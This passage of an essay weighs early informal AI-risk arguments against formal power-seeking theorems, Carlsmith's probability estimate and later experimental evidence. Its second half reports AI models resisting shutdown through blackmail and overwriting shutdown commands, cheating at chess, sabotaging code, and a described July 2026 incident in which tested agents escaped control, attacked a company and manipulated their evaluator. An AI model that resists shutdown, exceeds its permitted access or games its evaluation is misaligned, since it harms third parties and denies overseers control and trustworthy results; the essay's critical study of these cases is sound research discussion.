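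Supporters of a halt lasting decades have to do much more. They have to give good evidence for something close to line 5, have other people try hard to refute it, and show that countries could enforce the halt. They can lower the threshold by counting future generations. If this raises L from 100 to 10,000, the halt in the table is worthwhile when p is above 0.4 percent. But future generations would also miss the benefits of AI for as long as the halt lasted, so C would rise too, and the argument would depend on how long developers needed to make the technology safe.

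## Whether to ask for formal proof about systems not yet built

Aristotle wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that an educated person looks for only as much precision as a subject allows. He thought it was as foolish to demand strict proofs from an orator as to accept merely plausible arguments from a mathematician. People sometimes defend the early AI risk writers in the same way, arguing that critics should not have asked for proof because nobody could have proved anything about superintelligent machines in 2008 or 2014.

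Some critics did ask for proof. The software manager who wanted "actual proof" of the danger also wrote "Show me the code." He wanted to see a general-purpose AI, based on designs researchers were then working on, turn against its makers in a simple but realistic simulation. He also wanted a technical reason to expect the same behavior in larger, more complicated settings. He suggested filling the simulation with fake escape routes to see whether the AI tried to get out or just asked its makers what they meant. He planned to ignore the subject until somebody did this.

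The defense against demands like his has five steps:

1. A theorem about a system needs definitions that fit the system.
2. Before anyone has built a system, nobody knows which definitions will fit it.
3. So an early theorem is really about a stand-in, a simplified object that may differ from the system in ways that matter.
4. People who insist on a theorem or a working example before they take a danger seriously cannot foresee a danger that nobody has created yet.
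5. So it is a mistake to demand formal rigor from the early arguments.

Line 4 is hard to dispute. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nine years before anyone produced one, and ignoring him until then would have been unwise.

The manager agreed with something like lines 1 to 3. He knew of some formal work on AI risk, which concerned AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Such an agent might tamper with its own reward signal instead of doing its task. He objected that the proofs depended heavily on the details of AIXI, and that real designs, like the human brain, work quite differently. The objection is reasonable, but someone who makes it can't also complain that the early writers offered too few theorems. He actually wanted an experiment, and no system of the time was general enough for the one he described.

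### Theorems that came before the machines

Line 2 is too strong. In 1936, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer, Alan Turing proved that no procedure can work out, for every possible program, whether the program will eventually stop. His definition assumed unlimited memory but otherwise covered anything that follows a fixed list of instructions, so programmers still cannot write the procedure he ruled out.

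A theorem by E. Mark Gold has been a less useful guide to real systems. In 1967 he proved that a learner who sees only correct sentences cannot, in general, identify the grammar behind them, even after seeing an unlimited number. Many linguists took this as evidence that children must be born knowing a good deal about grammar. But Gold required the learner to settle on exactly the right grammar, whatever order the sentences came in. Language models now write grammatical English without meeting that standard, after training mostly on text in which nobody has marked the mistakes. Gold's proof is still correct, but his definition of learning did not fit the systems that people later built.

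Formal work on an unbuilt system can succeed if its definitions cover whatever people might build. Even with a theorem, people still need informal argument to judge whether the definitions do this.

### The power-seeking theorems

Instrumental convergence is a good test of the defense because people did formalize it. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; revised version published 2021) uses a standard model called a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions and collects a reward that depends on its current state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy collects more reward.

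Suppose an agent has to choose between two corridors. The left one leads to a single room, A. The right one leads to a lobby with doors to three rooms, B, C and D. The agent can never leave a room once it enters, and it will stay there so long that only that room's reward matters. If someone draws the four rewards independently from the same continuous distribution, each room has a one in four chance of having the highest, so the agent should go right in three quarters of the draws. With 99 rooms on the right, it should go right in 99 percent of the draws.

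Now suppose the agent is switched off if it enters room A. Under most draws, it then has a reason to avoid the room, even though nobody gave it an aversion to being switched off.

The theorem does not require random draws. Suppose the rewards are 10 in A, 3 in B, 2 in C and 0 in D, so that the agent goes left. Of the 24 ways to arrange these numbers among the rooms, six put the 10 in A and the other 18 put it on the right. The same is true for any four rewards without a tie for the highest.

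Turner and colleagues proved a general version for much more complicated environments, where actions can have uncertain results. If the larger region contains a copy of the smaller one, then exchanging the rewards of matching states turns any rewards that favor the smaller region into rewards that favor the larger one. Different starting rewards lead to different results, so the rewards that favor the smaller region can never outnumber those that favor the larger one. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player who dies at once reaches a single "game over" state, while a survivor can reach thousands of other outcomes. Most ways of assigning rewards to those outcomes therefore favor staying alive, even though most have nothing to do with the game's usual score.

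The power of a state can be defined, roughly, as the best average reward an agent can get from there on, averaged over the reward functions it might have. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can choose between two dead ends has a power of 2/3, and with three dead ends this rises to 3/4.

This work cleared up some confusions. Skeptics had suggested that people expected machines to seek power only because they imagined them as human. In the model, the tendency comes from the layout of the environment. Turner and colleagues also found that seeking power isn't always best. In one small example, one move leads to a state with power 3/4 and the other to a state with power 2/3, but the less powerful state is the better choice for two thirds of the reward draws. Someone writing an essay would probably not have found this.

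But they pointed out that their definition of power did not fit every agent. Some policy would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, yet it would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery. They offered a second definition, based on the best policy an agent knows about. Their example has five possible end states, with rewards again between 0 and 1. An agent that acts at random has a power of 1/2, one that knows how to reach three of the end states has 3/4, and one that knows how to reach all five has 5/6.

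Defenders could cite this to support line 2, since Turner and colleagues had to replace a definition once they considered more realistic agents. But the researchers spotted the problem without building anything.

### What the theorems leave open

As with Garfinkel's toy train, we can't infer from the count what training will produce. A developer who wants the agent to accept being switched off can put the highest reward in room A. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they thought it might still be hard to avoid one that encourages bad behavior. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. They also cautioned that they had not proved that superintelligent machines would seek power.

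A trained system also may not be an optimal agent. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a follow-up by Turner, partly addresses this by extending some of the theory to policies that are close to optimal. But Turner came to have a deeper doubt. In "Reward is not the optimization target" (2022), he argued that rewards shape what a system learns to do without necessarily becoming its goal. He later wrote that he sometimes fantasized about retracting the original paper, because it might mislead people into using optimal policies to predict how trained systems would behave.

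In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) examines the step from power being useful to machines seizing it. He points out that Bostrom's 2012 definition of instrumental convergence uses the word "implying" to join two claims. The first is that certain things, such as resources, would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals, and the second is that many intelligent agents will probably pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. Even agents that pursue power usually want a limited amount, but the case for catastrophe requires agents that would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

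His most inventive objection is a thought experiment called Dreamland. Suppose developers replace the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where the machine can count sheep in many different ways but can never leave. In the corridor example, this is like replacing room A with a building of 300 rooms. The agent should then go left in 300 of every 303 draws, or 99 percent. If the theorem is a good guide to what machines will do, developers can solve the problem by offering them Dreamland. But if a machine would see that all the sheep-counting rooms are much the same, we can predict little about what it will do from the number of rooms on either side.

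This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the theorem as a forecast. A defender can answer that the outcomes available to a machine that stays switched on differ in ways that matter for its goals, whereas ways of counting sheep don't. That seems right, but this answer relies on what the machine values and no longer on counting.

Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who used decision theory to study agents with randomly chosen desires. Gallow found a bias towards choices that leave more options for later. But he argued that disempowering humans might remove options, since there would be fewer agents to interact with. He concluded that the biases he found gave Bostrom at best weak support.

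The theorems therefore support part of the defense, because they are about a stand-in for systems not yet built, and people have to argue informally about how far the results carry over. But Bostrom could have separated the two claims in his definition without any mathematics or a superintelligent machine to examine.

### Carlsmith's estimate

Numbers can also make an argument more precise. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (April 2021), Carlsmith set out six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. He was then working at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or persuasion; make and carry out plans; and understand what they could gain from having power over people. He called a system misaligned if it would seek power in ways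 people had not intended.

| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
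| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The third premise fills much of the gap at line 5 of the original argument. Carlsmith gave reasons on both sides. Training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems. But a system might pretend to be aligned, or a company might use a risky one because its competitors were doing so. None of these reasons required a theorem or a dangerous machine. He also avoided assuming that AI systems maximize a utility function, which had made earlier versions of the argument easy to attack.

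He told readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". When he tried low and high values for each premise, the result ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate had risen to over 10 percent.

A reader who disagrees with Carlsmith can say which premise they would change and by how much, although Aristotle might have objected to giving two significant figures to an estimate that depends on the estimator's mood.

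### The multiple-stage objection

Carlsmith gave a shorter version of his argument with three premises, to which he assigned probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, for a combined probability of about 5 percent. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares assigned them 85, 95 and 95 percent, for a combined probability of about 77 percent.

He also thought that Carlsmith's method pushed the answer down. If someone divides a claim into n stages and tries to sound reasonably uncertain about each, the probabilities will tend to be around one half and their product around 1 in 2^n. That is about 1.6 percent with six stages and 12.5 percent with three. Carlsmith's estimate of 5 percent is between the two.

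Yudkowsky had named this the multiple-stage fallacy. The standard example is from August 2015, when the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50 percent chance at each stage, and so about a 2 percent chance overall. Trump won the nomination the following year.

The chance that A and B both happen is always P(A) × P(B|A), where P(B|A) is the chance of B if A has happened. People can misapply this rule because they find it hard to imagine how much they would learn from A. In an invented example, each of four stages has a 90 percent chance of going wrong if institutions are incompetent and a 10 percent chance if they are competent, and the two cases are equally likely. Each stage on its own has a 50 percent chance of going wrong, and multiplying 50 percent by itself four times gives about a 6 percent chance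 that all four go wrong. But once the first stage has gone wrong, the institutions are probably incompetent, so the later stages are more likely to go wrong too. The correct probabilities for the four stages are 50, 82, 89 and 90 percent, which multiply to about 33 percent.

Soares suspected he made the same mistake. When he quickly put numbers on all six of Carlsmith's premises, he got 69 percent instead of 77.

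Carlsmith replied that some claims do consist of several separate parts. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then get struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, you should multiply the probabilities. An argument should be divided where it naturally divides, and if one hidden factor drives several stages, that factor should become a premise. If Trump's skill as a campaigner got him through the stages, for instance, Silver should have asked how likely it was that Trump was a skilled campaigner. Carlsmith agreed that his own premises might share some hidden factors, but he saw no obvious reason why the difficulty of alignment should depend on when people build advanced AI.

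Carlsmith had already tried to guard against this bias by rewriting his argument in different ways, including as a list of ways for humanity to avoid catastrophe. That version gave a 95 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe. Soares was not reassured, because any one item on the list was enough for safety, and such a list pushes the estimate up. He suggested comparing it with a list on which survival requires every item: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research community. Someone who gave these 50, 75 and 60 percent would put the chance of survival at only 22.5 percent. Carlsmith answered that humanity might not need all three to survive.

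Both of them have a point. The number of stages can bias an estimate, and so can the choice of which outcome gets the long list of requirements. Carlsmith's shorter version doesn't settle the matter, because he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises and had tried to make his answers consistent. The objection is a reason to distrust the 5 percent estimate, but it doesn't support any particular replacement, including 77 percent.

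On the three-premise version, Soares's total is about 17 times Carlsmith's. The largest factor, 4.75, comes from their disagreement over whether misaligned systems would go on to disempower humanity. Their disagreement over alignment accounts for a factor of 2.7, and whether people will be able to build these systems by 2070 accounts for a factor of 1.3.

Much of that disagreement is about warnings. Soares thought that a system able to do a trillion dollars of damage would probably be able to kill everyone, so there might be no warning. He also expected people to waste any warning they got, citing the response to the coronavirus pandemic. Carlsmith pointed to the strong reactions to the much smaller nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. These are questions about politics and history, and a better definition of "goal" would do little to answer them.

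### Asking for clear premises instead

The defense is a good answer to someone who demanded theorems or experiments in 2014. Its main weakness is that an argument can have explicit premises and clear concepts before the system it describes exists. Carlsmith supplied both in 2021, and Grace did something similar a year later.

Defenders can reply that this is easier with hindsight. Carlsmith drew on years of objections, and he had seen machine learning become the dominant approach to AI. This excuses some of the early gaps, but not all of them. Garfinkel notes that when *Superintelligence* came out, machine learning had already largely overtaken older methods in which programmers wrote the rules by hand.

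A clearly stated argument can still have gaps, but a missing step is easier to find in a numbered list than in a collection of parables. Carlsmith later wrote that his report was "somewhat guilty" of paying too little attention to the trade-offs facing an AI that is not yet all-powerful. Such a system might want power and still decide that a takeover attempt was too risky.

The defense also poorly fits the people it is supposed to protect, because several of them wanted formal results. In 2015 Soares and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen published a model of instrumental convergence, partly because they considered the existing arguments "primarily philosophical". In their model, an agent moves resources between regions of a universe, and an agent that is indifferent to what happens in a region will usually strip it of anything useful. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* argues that this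 model and Turner's have similar problems.

The same year, Soares, Yudkowsky, Armstrong and Benja Fallenstein published a formal study of an agent with a shutdown button. If the agent expects a score of 100 for carrying on with its task and 20 if someone presses the button, it has a reason to stop anyone from pressing it. Adding 80 points to the score for being shut down removes that reason by making the agent indifferent. But the agent has no reason to keep the button working either, and it might build other machines without one. The researchers concluded that the problem was still unsolved. Their formal work on this stand-in was useful because it showed that an appealing solution fails even in a simple case.

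Now that researchers have capable AI systems to study, they can check some premises directly. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's argument as a set of narrower claims, including that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can look for evidence of this in existing models, which nobody could do in 2014. The part of the argument about the permanent disempowerment of humanity will always have to rely on inference, because researchers could not report on that outcome after it happened.

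Formal proof has not become much easier, though. Developers know every number inside a finished neural network, which is about as exact a description as they could have. But nobody can prove from those numbers that the system will never seek power, because nobody has worked out how to define "goal" or "seeking power" in terms of them. The early writers would have lacked these definitions even if they had had a machine to describe.

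Demanding a theorem before taking the risk seriously is still unreasonable, but the manager's request for a demonstration is much fairer than it was. His request for a reason to expect the same behavior in more complicated settings is harder to satisfy. An experiment on a current model is also a stand-in when the worry is about a more capable model that nobody has built, and researchers have to explain why the result should carry over. People who cite a well-behaved model as evidence that its successors will be safe have to explain this too.

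## What later AI systems showed about the informal predictions

Omohundro and Bostrom argued, years before any machine was capable of it, that machines would resist shutdown. In 2025, researchers began to report AI models doing this in experiments. Defenders of the early writers see this as proof that people can identify a danger through informal reasoning before anyone can test for it. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) connects the theory to these results, arguing that an assigned goal leads a system to the subgoals Omohundro and Bostrom described, and that the system protects itself if it also has tools and some awareness of its situation.

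Successful predictions are easy to find after the fact, so we should first decide what counts as one. The writer must have published the prediction before the result, and it must be specific enough that some results would have counted against it, which rules out "advanced AI will cause problems".

A correct prediction is stronger evidence for the early writers' views if skeptics thought the outcome was less likely. Suppose the early writers gave an outcome an 80 percent chance and it happens. The result favors them by 8 to 1 if skeptics had given it a 10 percent chance, but by only 8 to 7 if skeptics had given it 70 percent.

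Finally, the observation should not depend on a test that researchers designed to produce it. Such a test can show that a system can behave a certain way, but it is poor evidence of how often the system would do so elsewhere.

### Blackmail at a fictional company

In June 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published "Agentic Misalignment", a study that tested 16 leading models from several companies in fictional workplaces. In the best-known scenario, a model working for a company learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Several models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96 percent of the time, according to Anthropic's later post *Teaching Claude why*. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) adds that models often disobeyed direct orders not to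 cause harm. They also blackmailed more often when their written reasoning treated the scenario as real than when it treated it as a test.

Another experiment, by Palisade Research, tested only how models respond to shutdown. Partway through a series of maths problems, the models received an instruction to shut themselves down, and some overwrote the shutdown command. Grok 4 interfered with the shutdown about 90 percent of the time even in a strict version of the test, according to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*.

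The prediction clearly came before these results, and at least some skeptics had expected otherwise. In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in *Scientific American* that AI had never had to evolve, so it had not developed a survival instinct. But the results don't count against Garfinkel, because he had accepted instrumental convergence all along and denied only that it made a catastrophe likely.

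The blackmail study does badly on the last rule because the researchers deliberately removed less harmful options. They reasonably wanted to find out whether models would ever blackmail anyone, but a rate of 96 percent in that scenario is weak evidence of how often a model would do so in an ordinary office.

### Chimpanzees and scheming

A month after the study appeared, researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute repeated the rigor critique, this time about experiments. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compared research on AI "scheming" to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. They used "scheming" more broadly than Carlsmith had, to mean any covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals.

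The ape research caused great excitement at first. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan, signed "water bird". But her trainers had raised her like a child, and they relied on their favorite anecdotes. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every interaction with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and counted the signs. He found that trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it. In Nim's longest sequence, of 16 signs, he begged for an orange. Terrace had hoped to show that Nim could use language, but his results led funders to withdraw from the field.

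Summerfield and colleagues found similar faults in the research on scheming, including a reliance on anecdotes. In one well-known story, GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing.

Another fault was the lack of proper comparisons. In a study of AI models playing chess against a strong program, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board position in 74 percent of games. Summerfield and colleagues accepted that this was cheating, but the study also counted unexpected moves as "hacks", and these might just have been bad moves.

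Summerfield and colleagues also complained that researchers had no clear theory of what would count as scheming. If a model is told to recommend one dessert and wavers after learning that another is better, nobody is alarmed. But if a model is told both to finish its maths problems and to shut down, and wavers in the same way, researchers report that it resists shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues thought that the story around the test was often what made the result alarming. They compared a model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly without being inclined to hurt anyone offstage.

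This is a fair criticism of the blackmail study as a guide to how models usually behave. The comparison with an actor is less reassuring for a model with access to real computers, because an agent playing a burglar could actually steal something. A model that wavers over obeying a shutdown command may also be dangerous, even if it wavers over desserts for the same reason. Summerfield and colleagues wanted better experiments because they thought the risk should be taken seriously.

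### What researchers found next

In a later experiment, Gomez gave models a way to escalate the problem through a channel they did not control. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* reports that the blackmail rate across ten models fell from 38.73 percent to 1.21 percent. The instrumental explanation fits this result well, since a system that blackmails only to achieve its goal has little reason to do so when there is an easier way. But it does not explain why two models made coercive use of sensitive information even when nothing threatened them or their goals.

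Anthropic has since offered a different explanation. It thinks the blackmail came mainly from training on internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). If so, the models may have been imitating stories about AI instead of working out what their goals required. The early writers' warnings were presumably in that text too, and a prediction deserves less credit if it helped cause the behavior it described.

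*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to fix the problem. Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the test. Its researchers trained the models partly on cases quite different from the test. In these cases the user, not the AI, could reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or getting around oversight. This makes it less likely that the models only memorized the right answer to a famous scenario.

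Omohundro predicted that advanced systems would show the drives he described "unless explicitly counteracted", and Anthropic counteracted them, so the improvement does not refute him. However, his prediction is compatible with rates of both 96 percent and zero, so it is not a prediction about frequency.

Other kinds of misbehavior persist. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) reports cases of leading models sabotaging code, helping with fraud, mislabeling data and coaching whistleblowers. These are alignment failures, but not all of them support instrumental convergence, because a model that helps someone commit fraud may not be protecting any goal of its own.

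*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested the theory better. It gave AI agents realistic, low-stakes tasks so that the models would be less likely to suspect a test or play a role. Eight versions of the setup varied conditions such as whether the agent was monitored, whether it had permission, and whether it could finish the task honestly. After adjustments, instrumental behavior, such as self-preservation, appeared in 86 of 1,680 samples (5.1 percent) and in most of the models. The study did much of what Summerfield and colleagues had asked for, and 5 percent is probably a better guide than 96 percent to what an agent will do without much pressure.

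### The July 2026 incident

Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI let investigators from Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examine what the agents had done. The main finding about motive in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their test would be scored, and less to steal the answers.

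Many of these agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, but they still tried to get a passing score. The honest route was also blocked in the blackmail study, but in July it was blocked by accident, and the target was a real company. The July observation therefore satisfies the rule about contrived tests much better.

The Hugging Face attack also fits the central idea of instrumental convergence. The agents' goal of passing a test was harmless, but they took harmful steps because these seemed useful for achieving it. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot. A reader of the post suggested that the agents had simply tried very hard to complete their tasks. On this view, communicating with each other, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful side-goals.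 The reader offered this as a simpler explanation, but it is close to what Omohundro predicted.

The incident is weaker evidence for other parts of the thesis. These agents had much the same goal, so their behavior isn't evidence that different goals lead to the same behavior. Some of them also risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, which doesn't fit self-preservation. METR warned that its investigators had relied heavily on often unreliable AI tools to analyze more than a thousand very long records. Even so, the whole episode would be hard to dismiss as role-play.

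Later AI systems confirmed the modest prediction that capable agents with ordinary goals will sometimes take harmful steps nobody asked for because those steps help them reach their goals. The software manager who had wanted to see an AI look for a way out instead of asking its makers what they meant now has something close to that demonstration. It is still unknown whether more capable systems will take such steps often, or go as far as permanently taking power from people, and the formal version of instrumental convergence can't settle the question.

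### Whether understanding values was the hard part

The early writers' second prediction was that conveying human values to a machine would be very difficult. In 2023 Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that language models were already evidence against this prediction.

Barnett thought GPT-4 made it much easier to specify human values than MIRI had expected. He distinguished specifying values, which means having a function that people can consult to find out how good or bad any outcome is, from building an AI that understands those values or cares about them. He argued that GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person, and that it generally did what users meant, not just what they literally said. He agreed that MIRI had always expected a superintelligence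 to understand human values, and he did not claim that anyone had made an AI care about them.

Yudkowsky's essay "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" and a 2017 talk by Soares provide some good evidence of what MIRI had expected. In the essay, someone whose mother is in a burning building wishes for a genie to move her farther from the building's center. The wish doesn't require her to survive, so the genie can grant it by throwing her out. In the talk, Soares used the story of Mickey Mouse telling a magic broom to fill a cauldron. The broom keeps pouring and floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go.

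Yudkowsky replied that he had not thought at any point since 1996 that a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what humans would approve of. He said the hard part was shaping what it would prefer, and that he had written about the complexity of wishes because a complicated target is harder to get into an AI's preferences than a simple one. Barnett answered that he had explicitly not made the claim Yudkowsky was rejecting.

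One commenter tried to explain the dispute by asking how long a description of human values has to be. If it takes many bits, developers are unlikely to give an AI the right goal by luck. But a short piece of code could now tell a machine to ask GPT what is good. Another commenter replied that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is also short, and that nobody thinks this solves the alignment problem. The reply is right about motivation, since a machine that can get good advice may still ignore it. But it understates how useful language models are as tools. Developers can consult a model millions of times while training another system, which they could never do with a stranger on the phone.

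MIRI's 2017 technical agenda, which Barnett quoted, supports both sides. It warned that a system smart enough to work out the intended goals would not necessarily pursue them, just as people know why evolution made sex pleasurable but use contraceptives anyway. But it also called it "implausible if not impossible" to write out people's intentions in machine-readable form, even for simple tasks. It recommended that machines learn values from data, much as they learn to recognize cats.

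The July incident gives some support to the earlier prediction that a machine could understand people's intentions and still not follow them. METR describes agents that joined the attack despite recognizing that it was outside their assigned tasks. Barnett had written in 2023 that he didn't expect AI systems in the near future to fail dramatically on the cauldron task or anything similar. Attacking a company to pass a test is arguably quite similar. But unlike the agents, which recognized that they were going beyond their task, the broom gives no sign of knowing that Mickey wants a dry floor.

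Barnett was also right that the early writers had not expected machines to understand language so well so soon. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues acknowledged that the two of them hadn't predicted language ability like GPT-4's before AI could match humans at general science, and said that this had changed some of their views. If they assumed that AI would make useful judgments about values only just before superintelligence, they were wrong. It is still unclear whether developers can make a much more powerful system care reliably about those values.

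The quarrel also shows a drawback of informal writing, since Barnett and Yudkowsky could both read the old essays carefully and still disagree about what the essays predicted. If Yudkowsky had listed understanding, specification and motivation as separate problems, with a forecast for each, readers could have told much more easily which forecasts had failed. Martin's picture of a field filling in its outline has the same difficulty, because people can't tell whether the outline has changed unless they know what it was.

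### The sudden jump

Fast takeoff is the easiest of the three predictions to compare with events, because Yudkowsky described it in some detail in his 2008 debate with Hanson. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a 2022 post by Garfinkel, revisits the debate. Yudkowsky pictured "a brain in a box in a basement", with a small programming team using some deep insights to set off the intelligence explosion. When Hanson pressed him on the size of the jump, he suggested that once the AI had developed nanotechnology, economic output could plausibly rise by twenty orders of magnitude in not much more than a week, doubling about every two and a half hours.

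Yudkowsky's reasons included the small amount of data in a human genome and the large difference in achievement between humans and chimpanzees, which he attributed to a small improvement in the design of the brain. Garfinkel thought such reasons were far too weak for such an extreme prediction. Hanson had argued that Yudkowsky underrated computing power and "content", Hanson's term for, roughly, data. Both have been central to AI progress since then, although Hanson hadn't foreseen today's methods either.

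Measured progress has been fast, but nothing like this. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines results from many tests into a Capabilities Index. In "AI capabilities progress has sped up" and the September 2026 page "GPT-6 Astra", it gives scores of 125.8 for OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023), 142.3 for o1 (December 2024), 150 for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 167 for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026). These systems came from a large company with enormous computing power, and people were using AI widely long before GPT-6 Astra appeared.

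People disagree about what the index shows. Epoch found that the best score rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before, at around 15 points a year. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion can see this as an early sign of one. But Epoch's later analysis, with data up to September 2026, put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year, so progress had sped up and then held steady. Ramez Naam's "Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?" (September 2026) took the skeptical side and pointed to flat results on OpenAI's real research tasks.

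The apparent trend also depends on which models are included. Between the four models above, the score rose by a little under 10 points a year, then about 12, then about 16, which looks like continuing acceleration, but Epoch's trend uses more models and looks much straighter. A point on the index also doesn't represent a fixed amount of scientific ability or economic output, so a steady rise in the score could accompany either steady or accelerating effects on the world.

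The prediction that a small team with little computing power would make the breakthrough before AI had much effect on the world has failed, as far as anyone can tell from existing systems. The broader prediction, that progress will become explosive once AI can do most of the work of improving AI, remains undecided, because steady progress before that point doesn't show what will happen after it. Garfinkel's complaint was that nobody in the early 2000s had good enough reasons to be very confident of a fast takeoff, and he later clarified that he was not claiming a consensus against one.

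### The predictions that people forget

If informal reasoning gets credit for instrumental convergence, its failed predictions should also count against it. Garfinkel's post includes some clear examples. Until at least 1999, Yudkowsky argued that powerful nanotechnology would probably arrive suddenly, "no later than 2010", and lead to human extinction by default. In 2001 he apparently expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. Both predictions were specific enough to be proved wrong.

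The nanotechnology example is particularly relevant because the reasoning closely resembled the later case for AI risk. In both cases, the argument was that a new technology would arrive abruptly and people would not be able to control it. Yudkowsky was only about twenty at the time, and he has since disavowed everything he wrote before 2003. Garfinkel still thought the example was informative, since Yudkowsky had helped found an organization partly because of his belief about nanotechnology.

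Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked", said that a full review would look better for Yudkowsky, and thought there was about a 50 percent chance that he would want to correct something. After the discussion under *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, he conceded that he had not done enough to support his main claim, that people should give Yudkowsky's risk estimates no more weight than those of other thoughtful researchers. He said he might drop another example, about Yudkowsky's use of theorems on consistent choice. But he stood by his view that Yudkowsky's record suggested a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

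Ngo strongly disagreed with the post. He wrote that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for someone who works on new questions, and that many people with cleaner records had never made a big claim. He agreed that Yudkowsky tended to be overconfident, but thought that other people's opinions are mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and that the exact probabilities matter much less. The effective altruism movement had moved a long way towards Yudkowsky's view of AI over the previous decade, and Ngo thought this was better evidence than anything in Garfinkel's list.

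That last argument is weak, since Garfinkel's worry was that people were deferring to Yudkowsky too much. Ngo argued more convincingly that someone who noticed in 2008 that a machine might resist shutdown was doing something harder and more useful than someone who made careful forecasts about familiar subjects. Garfinkel accepted this, but pointed out that being first can also be a sign of getting ahead of the evidence.

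Another commenter used biological risks to show why the probabilities matter. The commenter had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of AI killing everyone at 99.99 percent. If that is right, preventing extinction from a pandemic makes a lasting difference in only one case in 10,000, compared with half of cases if the chance is 50 percent. Ngo answered that a funder should not take one of Yudkowsky's numbers without the rest of his outlook, including his doubts about whether more money for AI safety would help. Ngo preferred to divide resources among several outlooks, and gave Yudkowsky's a weight of perhaps 15 or 20 percent. A funder who does this still has to choose the weight, and the early predictions that came true offer little help unless someone also counts the ones that did not.
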